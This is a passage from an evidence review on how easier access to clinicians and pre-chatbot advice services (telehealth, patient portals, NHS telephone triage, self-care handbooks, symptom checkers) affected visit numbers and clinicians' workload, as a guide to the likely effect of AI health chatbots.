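| Advice with 25% false alarms, which everyone follows | 95 | 225 | 320 |
| Advice with 10% false alarms, but half of those who would have gone anyway ignore advice to stay at home | About 97 | About 175 | 272 |

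Useful visits rise and other visits fall only if the advice catches more than 60% of the episodes that need a visit and raises false alarms in fewer than 21% of those that don't (190 of 900). If it catches 95%, total visits also fall only if the false-alarm rate stays below 17%. The false-alarm rate affects workload most because nine in ten episodes don't need a visit. Per 1,000 episodes, each extra percentage point of false alarms adds nine visits, while each extra point of needed visits caught adds one.

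The requirement is much stricter for everyday symptoms. If only 8% of episodes would otherwise reach a doctor, as in the British survey, and a visit would be useful in 5%, false alarms must stay below about 3.4% for total visits to fall.

Even accurate advice can add to clinicians' workload if people follow warnings more readily than reassurance. In the last row of the table, people make better choices than without advice, but clinicians see 22 more patients.

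The advice also harms some people. Of the 60 people who needed a visit and would have made one anyway, it tells 3 to stay at home. A developer could make the advice more cautious. If this caught 99% of useful cases instead of 95% but raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 25%, it would add 4 useful visits and 135 unnecessary ones.

These calculations cover only the problems that people ask about. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and the RAND patients benefited because doctors found it during visits. A chatbot that correctly advises someone with a cold to stay home may also prevent a blood pressure check. To make up for that, it would have to raise matters the patient hadn't mentioned, such as their last blood pressure check, and doing so would sometimes lead to a visit too.

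## Easier access to a clinician: telemedicine, messages and walk-in clinics

Video calls, walk-in clinics and online messages make clinicians easier to reach. A patient with tingling fingers can talk to a doctor by video in her lunch break instead of taking a morning off work. But a clinician still has to deal with every extra patient who gets in touch, whereas a chatbot could answer them by itself. Studies of these services still help predict the effect of chatbots, because they show how many people don't ask their questions when asking is inconvenient, and how often a quick remote answer leads to a visit anyway.

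### The value of saved time

In the earlier example of a $75 American visit, the patient spends 121 minutes, only 20 of them with the physician. A video call that removed the travel and waiting would cut the full price to about $39. If people respond to a saving in time as they do to an equal saving in money, the full-price elasticity of −0.47 derived from the RAND experiment implies about 36% more visits.

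That forecast is too high for a real health service, because many problems need an examination and only some visits can move to video. Telemedicine also removes travel and waiting at the same time, so studies of it can't separate patients' response to each.

Distance seems to affect who uses telemedicine. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Episode Charges and Subsequent Visits After Telemedicine vs In-Person Care*, analysed 163,308 visits for ten common conditions at Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania. Video made up 23% of visits for patients who lived at least 24 kilometres away, 18% for those within 8 kilometres and 16% for those in between. These figures don't show how many people had stayed away from the doctor because of the journey.

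### New visits and replaced visits

Direct-to-consumer telehealth lets patients phone or video-call a doctor, usually one who works for a separate company and has never met them. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues studied its use for acute respiratory illnesses, such as colds, in insurance claims for over 300,000 American patients from 2011 to 2013 (*Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, 2017). They estimated that 12% of the telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new.

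A telehealth visit cost about half as much as an office visit, according to MeriTalk's *New RAND study finds telehealth unlikely to decrease health spending*, so telehealth saves money only if at least about half of telehealth visits replace an office visit. Far fewer did, so yearly spending on respiratory illness rose by $45 per telehealth user.

The effect on clinicians' time was even less favourable, because every 100 telehealth visits replaced only 12 other visits. If each replaced visit took fifteen minutes, a telehealth call would have had to take less than two minutes to keep clinicians' hours from rising. Ashwood told Health Data Management, in *Direct-to-consumer telehealth boosts spending through more utilization*, that the new use increased the time clinicians spent with patients.

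The 12% doesn't measure the share of doctor's visits that telehealth replaced. Telehealth could have replaced every doctor's visit for a cold and still produced this figure, if most callers would otherwise have stayed at home. The British and Danish surveys found that people contacted a GP about only 8% to 22% of symptoms, so 12% is about what we would expect if people called about ordinary symptoms.

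Retail clinics are walk-in clinics in pharmacies and supermarkets, where nurse practitioners usually treat minor problems such as sinus infections. Ashwood, Gaynor and colleagues (2016) used claims from the insurer Aetna to study visits for eleven such problems in *Retail clinic visits for low-acuity conditions increase utilization and spending*. They judged that 58% of the visits were new, meaning they added to patients' use of care rather than replacing visits elsewhere. According to HealthLeaders, the study compared 519,542 people who had used a retail clinic with 861,557 who had not.

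AJMC's *Surprise retail health clinics may increase healthcare use spending* reports that 93% of the retail clinic visits that replaced other care replaced an office visit and 7% replaced an emergency visit. So of every 100 retail clinic visits, 39 replaced an office visit, 3 replaced an emergency visit and 58 were new. Doctors' offices lost work, but clinicians as a whole gained it. According to Harvard Medical School's *Lower Prices, Higher Spending*, new visits added $35 a year per person to spending, and visits that replaced other care saved $21. The net increase of $14 was 21% of what these people spent on minor conditions.

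Lori Uscher-Pines, who worked on the telehealth study, attributed the higher share of new visits in telehealth to convenience: "the more convenient the location, the lower the threshold for seeking care" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *Study telehealth could increase medical spending*). By that logic, people should ask a chatbot even more questions they would never have taken to a doctor. But the two studies covered different illnesses and customers, so convenience may not explain the whole gap between 58% and 88%.

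Both studies may also overstate new use. People are more likely to try a telehealth service or a walk-in clinic in a year when they keep falling ill. They would have made more visits than healthier people even without the service, so some of those visits would be wrongly counted as new use.

Cuellar, Pomeroy and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Outpatient Care Among Users and Nonusers of Direct-to-Patient Telehealth*. They studied 660,546 privately insured Americans who had respiratory infections, urinary problems or eye disorders in 2017. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, telehealth users averaged 0.33 in-person visits for these problems, compared with 1.33 for non-users, which suggests that telehealth replaced many in-person visits.

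However, the study included only people with at least one visit. Telehealth users could qualify with a call alone, while everyone else needed an in-person visit. Each telehealth user also had at least one call, which brings their total to at least 1.33, so they did not use less care overall. The study left out people who stayed at home with the same symptoms, so it could not detect new use.

### What follows a remote visit

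A remote consultation creates more work if the doctor then has to see the patient in person. Dahlgren, Spånberg and colleagues (2023), in *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption*, studied this in Stockholm, where private companies offered consultations with a doctor through a phone app. They matched 50,430 people who used an app in the first half of 2018 with 98,914 who saw a doctor in person. The two groups had the same diagnoses and were similar in age, sex, education and number of chronic illnesses.

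Over the next six months, the app users averaged 1.097 further consultations, 14% more than the 0.962 expected if their use of care had changed in the same way as the other group's. Of the extra 0.135 consultations per user, 0.087 came in the first month, mostly through the app again.

Dahlgren and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some problems need a physical examination, and people who have installed an app may find it easier to use a second time. The app companies also earned a fee for every contact, whereas Stockholm's clinics got 60% of their income as a fixed sum per patient, so they had less to gain from extra appointments. The increase lasted for months after consultations about skin problems, but there was no clear increase after those about urinary and genital problems.

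The app cost patients 250 kronor, 50 more than a clinic visit. Its users apparently thought a shorter wait and not having to travel were worth the extra money.

The choice of comparison group probably exaggerates the 14%. The researchers excluded anyone who had used an app at any time in the half-year, so someone who saw a doctor in January and followed up by app in February was left out. This makes patients seen in person look as if they needed less follow-up. The estimate also leaves out the first consultation, so it can't show whether that consultation replaced a clinic visit.

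Patients may behave differently when their own doctor offers remote visits. Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Increased Access to Telemedicine*, studied this at Clalit, which provides health care to more than half of Israelis. During the lockdown of spring 2020, some Clalit doctors switched to phone and video far more readily than others. The researchers compared the two groups' patients before the lockdown and in the four weeks after it, when daily life had largely returned to normal. In those four weeks, patients whose doctors had switched more readily had 30% of their primary care visits remotely, compared with 8% for the others. Because the researchers grouped patients by their doctor's habits, the comparison doesn't depend on which patients chose remote visits.

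Easier access raised the share of people who started a new episode of primary care by 3.5%. Each episode cost about 5% less in both the published article and the 2021 working paper. Total health costs per person fell by 3%. Doctors wrote 5% fewer prescriptions and made fewer referrals to specialists and for scans. The researchers looked for missed urinary infections, heart attacks and broken bones and found no sign of them.

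Doctors' workload may not have fallen along with costs. Patients normally had 0.31 follow-up visits in the week after a first visit, and easier remote access raised that by 8.2%. Including the extra first visits, doctors had about 5.5% more contacts with patients. If 22% of all contacts had moved from the clinic to the phone, remote visits would have had to be about a quarter shorter than clinic visits to keep doctors' hours the same. The cost figures don't show whether remote visits were shorter, because the study priced both kinds of visit equally.

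Since Clalit's patients pay nothing for either kind of visit, the results also give a rough idea of how demand responds to time. If a remote visit cuts the patient's time from 121 minutes to 20, as in the American example, moving 22% of visits to the phone lowers the average time per visit by 18%. A 3.5% rise in use then implies an elasticity of about −0.2, or −0.3 including follow-ups. Both figures imply a weaker response than −0.47, but Israeli visits may take less time than American ones, in which case the true response would be stronger.

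### A comparison of American regions

The largest recent study found no clear change in visits. In *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023*, Mafi, Vangala and colleagues (2026) analysed insurance claims for 3.04 million American adults. In 2020, telemedicine made up 41% of visits in the fifth of regions that used it most and 2.5% in the fifth that used it least. The researchers compared how care changed in these two groups between 2019 and the years 2021 to 2023.

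Visits in the high-telemedicine regions fell by 2.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval from an 8.1% fall to a 3.6% rise). Spending fell by 0.5% (from a 13.1% fall to a 13.9% rise). Mafi and colleagues conclude that their findings ease concerns about large increases in spending.

The intervals include important effects. Before the pandemic, 1,000 of these adults made about 7,900 visits a year, and the results are compatible with anything from 640 fewer to 285 more. Average spending was about $9,300 per person a year, and telemedicine could have reduced that by as much as $1,200 or increased it by as much as $1,300. The interval for visits barely includes a 3.5% increase, like the one in Israel.

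The study does provide evidence against the idea that nearly all telemedicine visits are new. If telemedicine's share of visits in 2021 to 2023 was still 10 percentage points higher in the high-use regions, and 88% of those additional telemedicine visits had been new, total visits would have risen by almost 10%. They rose by at most 3.6%, so under the same assumption about telemedicine's share, no more than about a third of the additional telemedicine visits were new.

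The gap between regions may have been smaller than 41% versus 2.5%, because much telemedicine use was temporary. At Penn Medicine, telemedicine fell from 9.8% of visits in 2020 to 4.0% in 2024, according to *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024*. If use fell similarly in other regions, Mafi and colleagues were looking for the effect of a much smaller gap.

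The regions also differed in where they were and how rural they were. More than half of the people in the low-telemedicine regions lived in rural areas, compared with 5% in the high-telemedicine regions. The low-telemedicine regions were mostly in the Midwest and South, and the high-telemedicine regions in the Northeast and West. The researchers adjusted for rural residence and earlier diagnoses, and found that visits had followed similar trends in both groups in 2018 and 2019. But Covid could still have disrupted care differently in Boston and rural Iowa for reasons unrelated to telemedicine.

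To check for this, Mafi and colleagues looked at spending on injuries, which telemedicine shouldn't affect. That spending rose 9% more in the high-telemedicine regions, with an interval that seems to run from a fall of 18% to a rise of 44%. The estimate is too imprecise to offer much reassurance. They also left mental health care, one of the main uses of telemedicine, out of their count of visits because its trends had differed between the regions before the pandemic.

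If convenience creates demand, telemedicine should add the most visits where people live far from a doctor. The estimates fit that pattern, with a rise of 3.4% in rural areas and a fall of 4.4% in urban ones, but their intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who chooses a video visit

Zhang and colleagues found far more favourable results for telemedicine at Penn Medicine. They matched video visits with in-person visits by patients with similar diagnoses, ages, insurance and other characteristics. Charges for related care around the time of the visit, excluding the fees for the visit itself, averaged $96.60 for video patients and $509.21 for in-person patients. Video patients also had 23% fewer further visits within the episode. David Asch, one of the researchers, told HealthDay (2026) that for many patients "telemedicine can be a complete solution".

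A gap of that size could arise even if video made no difference to anyone's care. For example, say patients who need tests have $900 in charges and the rest have $50, however they see the doctor. If 5.5% of video patients and 54% of in-person patients need tests, the average charge is $97 for video and $509 in person. Economists call this selection, meaning that the averages differ because the two groups contain different kinds of patients.

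Matching removes selection only if the records include the reasons people chose one kind of visit. A patient with a mild cough and a patient who is struggling to breathe may both have "respiratory symptoms" on their records, but the patient struggling to breathe is much more likely to come in. The gap in charges was $829 for respiratory symptoms, $992 for abnormal findings without a diagnosis and $69 for depression. For anxiety, video patients had charges $38 higher. A visit about anxiety is mostly conversation in either setting, so people with worse anxiety have less reason to avoid video.

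Some of the gap could be a real effect, since doctors who can examine a patient may find more reasons to order tests. But the total also includes charges from the seven days before the visit, which the visit could hardly have caused. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that patients with milder conditions may have chosen video.

Selection can also make telemedicine look more expensive than it is. In the Israeli data, later costs were 5% higher for patients who began an episode remotely than for those who began it in person. But the remote group was about three years older on average and had more chronic illnesses. When the researchers compared patients by their doctors' habits, remote access appeared to lower costs.

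Cao, Chen and Smith (2023), in *Use telehealth as needed*, studied 16,222 Americans aged 65 or over. During the first months of the pandemic, emergency visits fell by 16% among people who saw doctors only in person, by 46% among those who used only telehealth, and by 64% among those who had no appointments. Visits did not fall among people who used both telehealth and in-person care, who had been the sickest beforehand. People who stayed well had less need of both appointments and emergency care, so these figures don't show that avoiding doctors prevents emergencies.

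### Why the results differ

| Service | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American telehealth companies | Users and non-users | 88% of telehealth visits were new |
| American retail clinics | Users and non-users | 58% of clinic visits were new |
| Swedish telemedicine apps | Users and similar patients seen in person | 14% more consultations in the next six months |
| Remote visits in Israel | Patients of doctors who used them more or less | 3.5% more people started an episode of care |
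| All telemedicine in the United States | Regions that used it more or less | 2.4% fewer visits (from −8.1% to +3.6%) |
| Video visits at Penn Medicine | Matched video and in-person visits | 23% fewer further visits |

Both findings could be correct. Ashwood and colleagues report new use as a share of telehealth visits, while Mafi and colleagues report the change in all visits. If telehealth companies handle 1% of a region's visits and 88% of those are new, total visits rise by only 0.9%, which a study like Mafi's could not detect.

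The services differ too. A telehealth company offers a doctor within minutes and can draw on doctors from a wide area, so it can meet new demand. A family doctor who starts offering video visits usually still works the same hours, so new demand may lengthen the wait without adding visits, as at the practice with 100 appointments a week. Fixed hours could therefore have hidden extra demand in both Israel and the American regions. Payment matters as well, since Clalit's doctors earn no more for an extra visit, while the Swedish companies did earn more.

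Chatbots are easy to reach, like the telehealth companies, and the number of doctors doesn't limit how many questions they can answer. But the visits they recommend have to fit into clinicians' existing hours, as the Israeli visits did.

### Messages between visits

Many health systems let patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app that also shows test results. Sending a message takes even less effort than a video call. Health systems hoped that messages would replace visits and let each doctor look after more people.

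In *The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health*, Bavafa, Hitt and Terwiesch followed nearly 100,000 patients of an American health system from 2008 to 2013, while it introduced free messaging ("e-visits"). Patients who began sending messages went on to make about 6% more office visits. After doctors began using messages, they accepted 15% fewer new patients each month. Existing patients took up more of the doctors' time, which left fewer places for people who were looking for a doctor.

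Earlier research had concluded that messages reduce office visits, and the team's 2016 working paper, *The Impact of e-Visits in Primary Care*, shows how the choice of comparison group could explain this. When the team compared patients who had started using messages only with those who would start later, messages seemed to cut office visits by about 10%. When they added patients who never used messages, the estimate became an increase of 6% to 7%. The apparent drop may arise because people start writing to their doctor as they recover from an illness, when their visits would fall anyway.

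The researchers also tried to remove selection by using how often each doctor exchanged messages with other patients, which a given patient doesn't control. The estimated increase was about six times as large, but too imprecise to rule out 6%.

Bavafa and colleagues call the extra visits a gateway effect. A patient's message may mention something that the doctor feels obliged to examine, or the doctor's reply may leave the patient unsure. They cite a study of a health insurer's website in which clear information cut related phone calls by 29%, while ambiguous information increased them. A chatbot that tells someone their tingling fingers are "probably nothing, but could be serious" might have the same effect as the ambiguous information.

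Patients now send far more messages than they did during that study. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports research by Long and colleagues on more than 2,000 American hospitals and 47,000 clinics. Between 2020 and 2025, messages from patients rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per patient per year. Office visits rose by 17%, from 2.37 to 2.77, while phone calls fell by 6%. Messages written by clinicians and their staff rose from 4.59 to 5.70, according to Healthcare Dive.

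The rise in office visits is poor evidence of a gateway effect, because many people avoided clinics in 2020, but there is also no sign that the 1.5 extra messages per patient replaced many visits. If each message takes three minutes, as in the earlier example, a practice with 2,000 patients needs about 150 more hours a year to deal with them. AI can now draft some of the replies. Earlier research cited in AJMC found that over 30% of patients' messages were administrative, so not all of this work requires medical judgement.

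In Croatia, too, a family doctor's daily contacts with patients rose from 26 in 2019 to 70.5 in 2025, mostly through phone calls and emails, according to *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices*. Examinations also rose over the same period, from 6.6 to 9.5 a day.

### Charging for replies

Some American health systems now charge for replies to patients' messages that need medical judgement. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began charging in November 2021, and it warns patients of the possible charge before they send a message. Weekly messages fell from 59,648 to 57,925, or 2.9%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More health systems are billing for electronic patient-provider messages, study shows*.

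Clinicians charged for only about 2% of message threads, according to *Number of MyChart messages drops after hospitals start billing for them* in Becker's Hospital Review, so the warning probably deterred more people than the charges did. Nearly all patients still paid nothing, so the small drop doesn't mean they would ignore a fee on every message.

Messages at the Mayo Clinic also fell modestly after it introduced charges, according to Physician's Weekly (2024). Healio's *Billing patient portal messages means fewer messages, somewhat satisfied providers* (2025) reports that a slim majority of Mayo clinicians were satisfied with the policy.

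Whether fewer messages save clinicians' time depends on which ones patients stop sending. In Tradeoffs' *How Patients and Providers Respond to Electronic Messaging Fees*, a commentator describes prescribing antibiotics for a urinary infection by message, which takes little time and avoids a visit. Questions about a new symptom such as heart palpitations can take hours of back-and-forth messages, and a visit would settle them faster. If a fee leads both patients to book a visit instead, the doctor saves time on the palpitations but spends more on the infection.

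## Advice without a doctor before chatbots: telephone lines, handbooks, the internet and symptom checkers

Self-care handbooks and telephone advice lines made medical advice cheap long before chatbots did, without changing the price of a visit. That makes them the closest precedents for AI advice.

### A phone call before the appointment

The best evidence on telephone advice comes from ESTEEM, a trial of triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care and from whom). *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 42 English practices to one of three ways of handling patients who phoned to ask for a GP appointment that day. In one group a GP phoned the patient back, in another a nurse did so using triage software, and the rest carried on as usual. The GP or nurse could give advice,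 book an appointment or arrange another call.

The researchers counted each patient's contacts with primary care and emergency departments over the next 28 days. The second row of the table leaves out the triage call itself, which 93% of patients in the GP group and 89% in the nurse group received.

| Per patient, over 28 days | Usual care | GP phones first | Nurse phones first |
|---|---|---|---|
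| All contacts | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Contacts apart from the triage call | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Cost of the triage call | £0 | £13.01 | £6.83 |
| Cost of other GP consultations | £66.39 | £51.66 | £57.25 |
| Total cost | £75.41 | £75.21 | £75.68 |

Patients saw a GP face to face 39% less often when a GP phoned them first and 20% less often when a nurse did. In the GP group, other GP consultations cost £14.73 less per patient, but the calls cost £13.01 and extra nurse appointments cost most of the remaining £1.72. So triage moved work from the consulting room to the telephone, and from GPs to nurses, without reducing it.

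A chatbot would not need a clinician to make the call. If software had achieved the same results as the GPs did by phone, the remaining care would have cost about £62 per patient, 18% less than usual care. If it had only matched the nurses, the saving would have been 9%. Both figures overstate what a chatbot would save, because everyone in the trial had already asked for an appointment, so the advice could not send anyone to a doctor who wasn't already trying to see one.

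The GPs settled more problems by phone than the nurses. After a GP's call, 21% of patients had no further contact in the 28 days, compared with 8% after a nurse's call. The GPs' calls were also shorter, at about four minutes compared with six and a half. One possible reason is that a GP can prescribe and decide alone that the patient doesn't need an examination.

ESTEEM is the strongest evidence on telephone triage because it was randomised, but twelve practices withdrew after learning which group they were in, ten of them from the nurse group. The researchers replaced them from a waiting list, so the nurse results may come from practices that found the system unusually easy to run.

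About 150 English practices adopted a "telephone first" system, in which a GP phones every patient who wants an appointment. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* (Newbould, Abel and colleagues, 2017) used workload data from 59 of them. Face-to-face consultations fell from 13.0 to 9.3 a day per 1,000 patients, and telephone consultations rose from 3.0 to 12.2. On these averages, 9.2 extra calls replaced 3.7 visits, so GPs would save time only if a call took less than 40% as long as a visit.

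Newbould and colleagues estimated that GPs' total consulting time rose by 8%, with an interval from a 1% fall to a 17% rise. Estimates for individual practices ranged from about a third less consulting time to nearly 80% more. The study had no comparison practices for workload, so its evidence is weaker than ESTEEM's.

Part of the increase may have come from people who used to give up because of the wait. Patients rated the time they waited to see or speak to someone 20 points better on a 100-point scale, and a shorter wait attracts requests, as at the practice with 100 appointments a week. The two companies selling the system had promised less work for GPs and fewer emergency visits, and NHS England had repeated a claim that practices using it had 20% lower emergency department use. Newbould and colleagues found that emergency attendance did not change at first and then grew slightly more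 slowly, while hospital admissions rose by 2%.

### National advice lines

In ESTEEM, people phoned their own practice to book. NHS Direct, which opened in 1998, was a national line that anyone in England could ring at any hour to ask a nurse for advice. In *Impact of NHS Direct on demand for immediate care*, Munro, Nicholl and colleagues (2000) studied the line's first year in three areas with a total of 1.3 million people, who made about 68,500 calls.

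Use of ambulances and emergency departments did not clearly change. Calls to GP cooperatives, the groups of doctors who cover nights and weekends, had been rising by 2.0% a month and began to fall by 0.8% a month. In six nearby cooperatives without NHS Direct, calls kept rising at about the same rate, so NHS Direct probably relieved the out-of-hours doctors a little. However, the researchers could not measure daytime GP appointments, which many callers probably made after a nurse told them to see their GP.

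The advice nurses gave suggests why the effect was small. Depending on the area, they told 30% to 35% of callers to look after themselves and sent most of the others to a GP or an emergency department. If everyone had followed this advice, roughly 65 to 70 of every 100 callers would have gone on to another service. Without the advice, the figure would have been at least 61, because 61% of callers surveyed said they would otherwise have contacted their GP, and some of the rest would presumably have gone to hospital. Munro and colleagues likewise concluded that several opposing effects roughly balanced each other.

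The same reasoning applies to any adviser. If everyone follows the advice, visits fall only when the adviser recommends care less often than users would have sought it without the advice.

NHS Direct was also too small to change overall demand much. *Exploring the effect of changes to service provision* reports population surveys that showed no drop in the use of traditional services after NHS Direct and walk-in centres opened. But telephone helplines received only 6% of people's first contacts about unplanned care in 2002, so the service could have changed what most of its callers did with little effect on national totals.

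NHS 111 later replaced NHS Direct. Its call handlers have no clinical qualifications, but nurses and other clinicians support them. The handlers read out questions from software called NHS Pathways. The questions continue until the caller reports a symptom of a condition that the software can't safely rule out, and it then assigns a level of care. The procedure is cautious because it recommends home treatment only after the caller's answers have ruled out each serious possibility.

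*Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013) compared four areas that tried the service with three that didn't. In the first year, emergency calls, emergency department visits and urgent care showed no overall change, but emergency ambulance incidents rose by 2.9% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%). Calls to NHS Direct fell by 19%, as planned. Total activity grew in every pilot area, and would have grown even if NHS 111 had taken over all the calls to NHS Direct and out-of-hours GPs. According to the BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013), the caller was judged to need primary or urgent care in more than half of triaged calls.

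*Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) uses records from the Bradford area of northern England to compare callers who got advice with callers who hung up before anyone answered. Within 72 hours, 21% of the 168,609 callers who went through triage attended an emergency department, compared with 7.2% of the 19,056 who hung up.

Emergency visits were nearly three times as common among callers who were triaged as among those who hung up, but the two groups probably weren't alike. Someone with crushing chest pain is more likely to stay on the line than someone with a rash, and some who hung up may have used the NHS 111 website instead. Adjusting for age, sex, deprivation and time of day made little difference, but there was no record of how ill the people who hung up were. The extra visits weren't mostly trivial, since about 85%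 of the emergency visits after triage required the department's facilities, compared with 80% among those who hung up.

### Whether callers do as they are told

Advice changes clinicians' workload only if people act on it. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) linked NHS 111 calls in London from 2013 to 2017 to records of what callers did next. Callers followed the advice in 49% of cases. About 80% of those told to look after themselves used no other service, but only about 43% of those told to go to an emergency department went there first, and 35% of those told to contact primary care did so first.

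On these figures, people follow reassurance more readily than warnings, the opposite of the assumption in the earlier example where accurate advice added 22 visits. But the London records included visits to out-of-hours GPs and omitted daytime ones, so a caller who saw the family doctor the next morning appears to have sought no care. The records therefore overstate how often callers followed advice to stay at home and understate how often they followed advice to see a GP. Two thirds of the records also didn't include the advice given.

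Data that include daytime GPs partly confirm the pattern. In *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, Pilbery, Smith and colleagues (2024) followed 56,102 Bradford calls in which NHS 111 recommended primary care. The caller's next contact was with primary care in 48% of cases, and in 39% there was no further recorded contact within 72 hours. Some of these callers may have recovered, and others may have failed to get an appointment, since many of the recorded contacts came later than NHS 111 had specified. The records would also miss visits to pharmacists and opticians.

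So cautious advice adds fewer visits than it recommends. If, among people who had planned to stay at home, a chatbot told 30% to see a doctor and half of those went, the added-referral rate would be 15%. People who ignore the advice may still worry for nothing or miss treatment they need.

### Handbooks, the internet and well-informed patients

Handbooks explain common symptoms and when to see a doctor, but readers must decide for themselves and book their own appointments, without a call handler's help. *Effect of a Self-Care Education Program on Medical Visits*, by Donald Vickery and colleagues, reported a randomised trial from 1983 in which an American health plan gave some of its members self-care material. Those members made 17% fewer visits in total and 35% fewer for minor illnesses. Vickery had co-written a popular self-care handbook, so he had an interest in the result.

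A later randomised trial found no such effect. David Heaney and colleagues sent self-care booklets to patients of 20 Scottish practices and reported in the BMJ in 2001 that neither of two booklets significantly changed the use of health services. Both trials were randomised, so their results probably differ because of the material or the patients. A health plan's members may also have been easier to reach than a random sample of a practice's patients, many of whom perhaps never opened the booklet.

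Knowledge can also make people more willing to see a doctor. Donald Kenkel's *Consumer Health Information and the Demand for Medical Care* (1990) used a survey that tested Americans on the symptoms of common diseases. Better-informed people were more likely to visit a physician, but among those who went, knowledge was not clearly related to how much care they used. Kenkel concluded that poorly informed people underestimate what medicine can do for them. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because people also learn about diseases from their doctors.

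The internet gave people far more information than any handbook. In *Mums Go Online*, Sofia Amaral-Garcia and colleagues studied births in England between 2000 and 2011, comparing places where internet access differed for technical reasons. Mothers with better access were 2.5% more likely to have a caesarean section. The increase came from planned operations among first-time mothers, and neither mothers nor babies were healthier for it. Nearly all these women would have given birth under medical care anyway, so the study shows that information changed the care they received but can't show whether it makes people more likely to seek care.

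Doctors who fall ill are about as well informed as a patient can be. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, 2022) uses Swedish records to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines on medicines. Patients without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time, and similar patients who were doctors or doctors' close relatives did so 3.8 percentage points less often. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena, 2021) compares doctors with other patients in the American military's health system. The doctors were only slightly more likely to get recommended care and avoid care of little value.

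These results cast doubt on the idea that good advice would correct most of patients' mistakes. If people skipped useful drugs mainly out of ignorance, doctors should skip far fewer than other people do. Some of the doctors may have had good reasons to depart from a guideline, in which case an informed choice would look like carelessness. Both studies compare people who differ in more than knowledge, and neither measures whether expertise changes the total number of visits.

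### Symptom checkers

Symptom checkers are websites and apps where users answer questions about a health problem and get a list of possible causes and advice on what to do. Before chatbots built on language models, they used fixed rules or tables of diseases and symptoms. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies published up to 2018.

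One study of 23 symptom checkers found that they listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of test cases, while physicians did so in 72% of a similar set. None of the six studies that looked at safety found a problem, but most were small and short, and Chambers and colleagues considered the evidence weak. Most comparisons found the tools less accurate or more cautious than clinicians when recommending care. One Dutch system told people to see a doctor in 85% of cases, including for symptoms they could have treated themselves.

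In a later test, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues entered 50 invented cases into 12 symptom checkers in early 2020 (*Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, 2021). The tools recommended a health service 52% of the time when home treatment was appropriate, and recommended too little care 28% of the time in emergencies. In the earlier example of 1,000 symptom episodes, total visits fell only if the false alarm rate stayed below about 17%. The rate for these tools was about three times that.

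These accuracy figures no longer reflect what AI can do, but the evidence on how people respond to cautious advice is less dated.

The evidence on symptom checkers is thin, and Chambers and colleagues found it mixed. In a six-month British pilot of webGP, 18% of users said they had planned to book an appointment but then didn't. The pilot had no comparison group, and nobody asked how many people had booked because of the tool. In another study, students who looked up an invented illness on Google or the health website WebMD were more inclined to seek treatment than students who didn't.

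The strongest study in the review is a randomised trial of Internet Doctor, a website that gave advice on coughs, colds and similar complaints. Patients with access to it contacted doctors less than those without. But they contacted NHS Direct more, because the site sent people who needed treatment to that telephone line. As in ESTEEM, part of the work had moved to someone else. Patients with access were also ill for longer.

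Miller, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, offered a symptom checker called Ada to 523 patients in a London GP's waiting room to estimate how many people it would divert from seeing the GP. Of those who answered, 86% said it would not have changed their plans, about 9% said they would have treated themselves or gone to a pharmacy, and another 4% said they would have delayed the appointment by a few days. The true diversion rate could be higher or lower, because the patients were answering a hypothetical question after they had already made the journey, and some of the researchers worked for Ada's developer.

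The largest deployment in this group also used Ada. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* (Morse, Ostberg and colleagues, 2020) describes 26,646 assessments over nine months on the website of Sutter Health, which runs 24 hospitals in Northern California. Only 1% of the assessments ended with advice that the person could safely manage at home. Another 13% ended with a suggestion to use a pharmacy, and the remaining 86% with advice to get medical care, ranging from an appointment in two or three weeks to an ambulance.

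If everyone had followed that advice, visits would have fallen only if more than 86% of users had already planned to seek care. The assessments were anonymous, so Morse and colleagues could not find out what users did afterwards. They considered the advice broadly similar to that of American nurse lines, which had put 24% to 36% of callers in the least urgent category, compared with 20% of users at Sutter.

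The share of people whom an adviser sends to no other service is a rough measure of how cautious the adviser is. The April 2024 figure comes from *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*.

| Adviser | Told to look after themselves |
|---|---|
| NHS Direct nurses, first year | 30% to 35% |
| NHS 111 by telephone, September 2018 | 14% |
| NHS 111 online, April 2024 | 8% |
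| Ada at Sutter Health, 2019–20 | 1% |

The services had different users and categorized their advice differently, so the table doesn't prove that software is more cautious than nurses. In 2017 pilots, four online NHS systems advised 18% of users to care for themselves, compared with 14% for the telephone service at the time. But none of these services told more than about a third of people to stay at home, while surveys find that people don't consult anyone about most of their everyday symptoms.

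Cautious triage still missed some urgent cases. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* cites research in which 11% of the NHS 111 callers advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged that 88% of those who came had urgent needs.

### How much diversion would be enough

| Precedent | Effect on visits | Strength of the evidence | Cautious by design? |
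|---|---|---|---|
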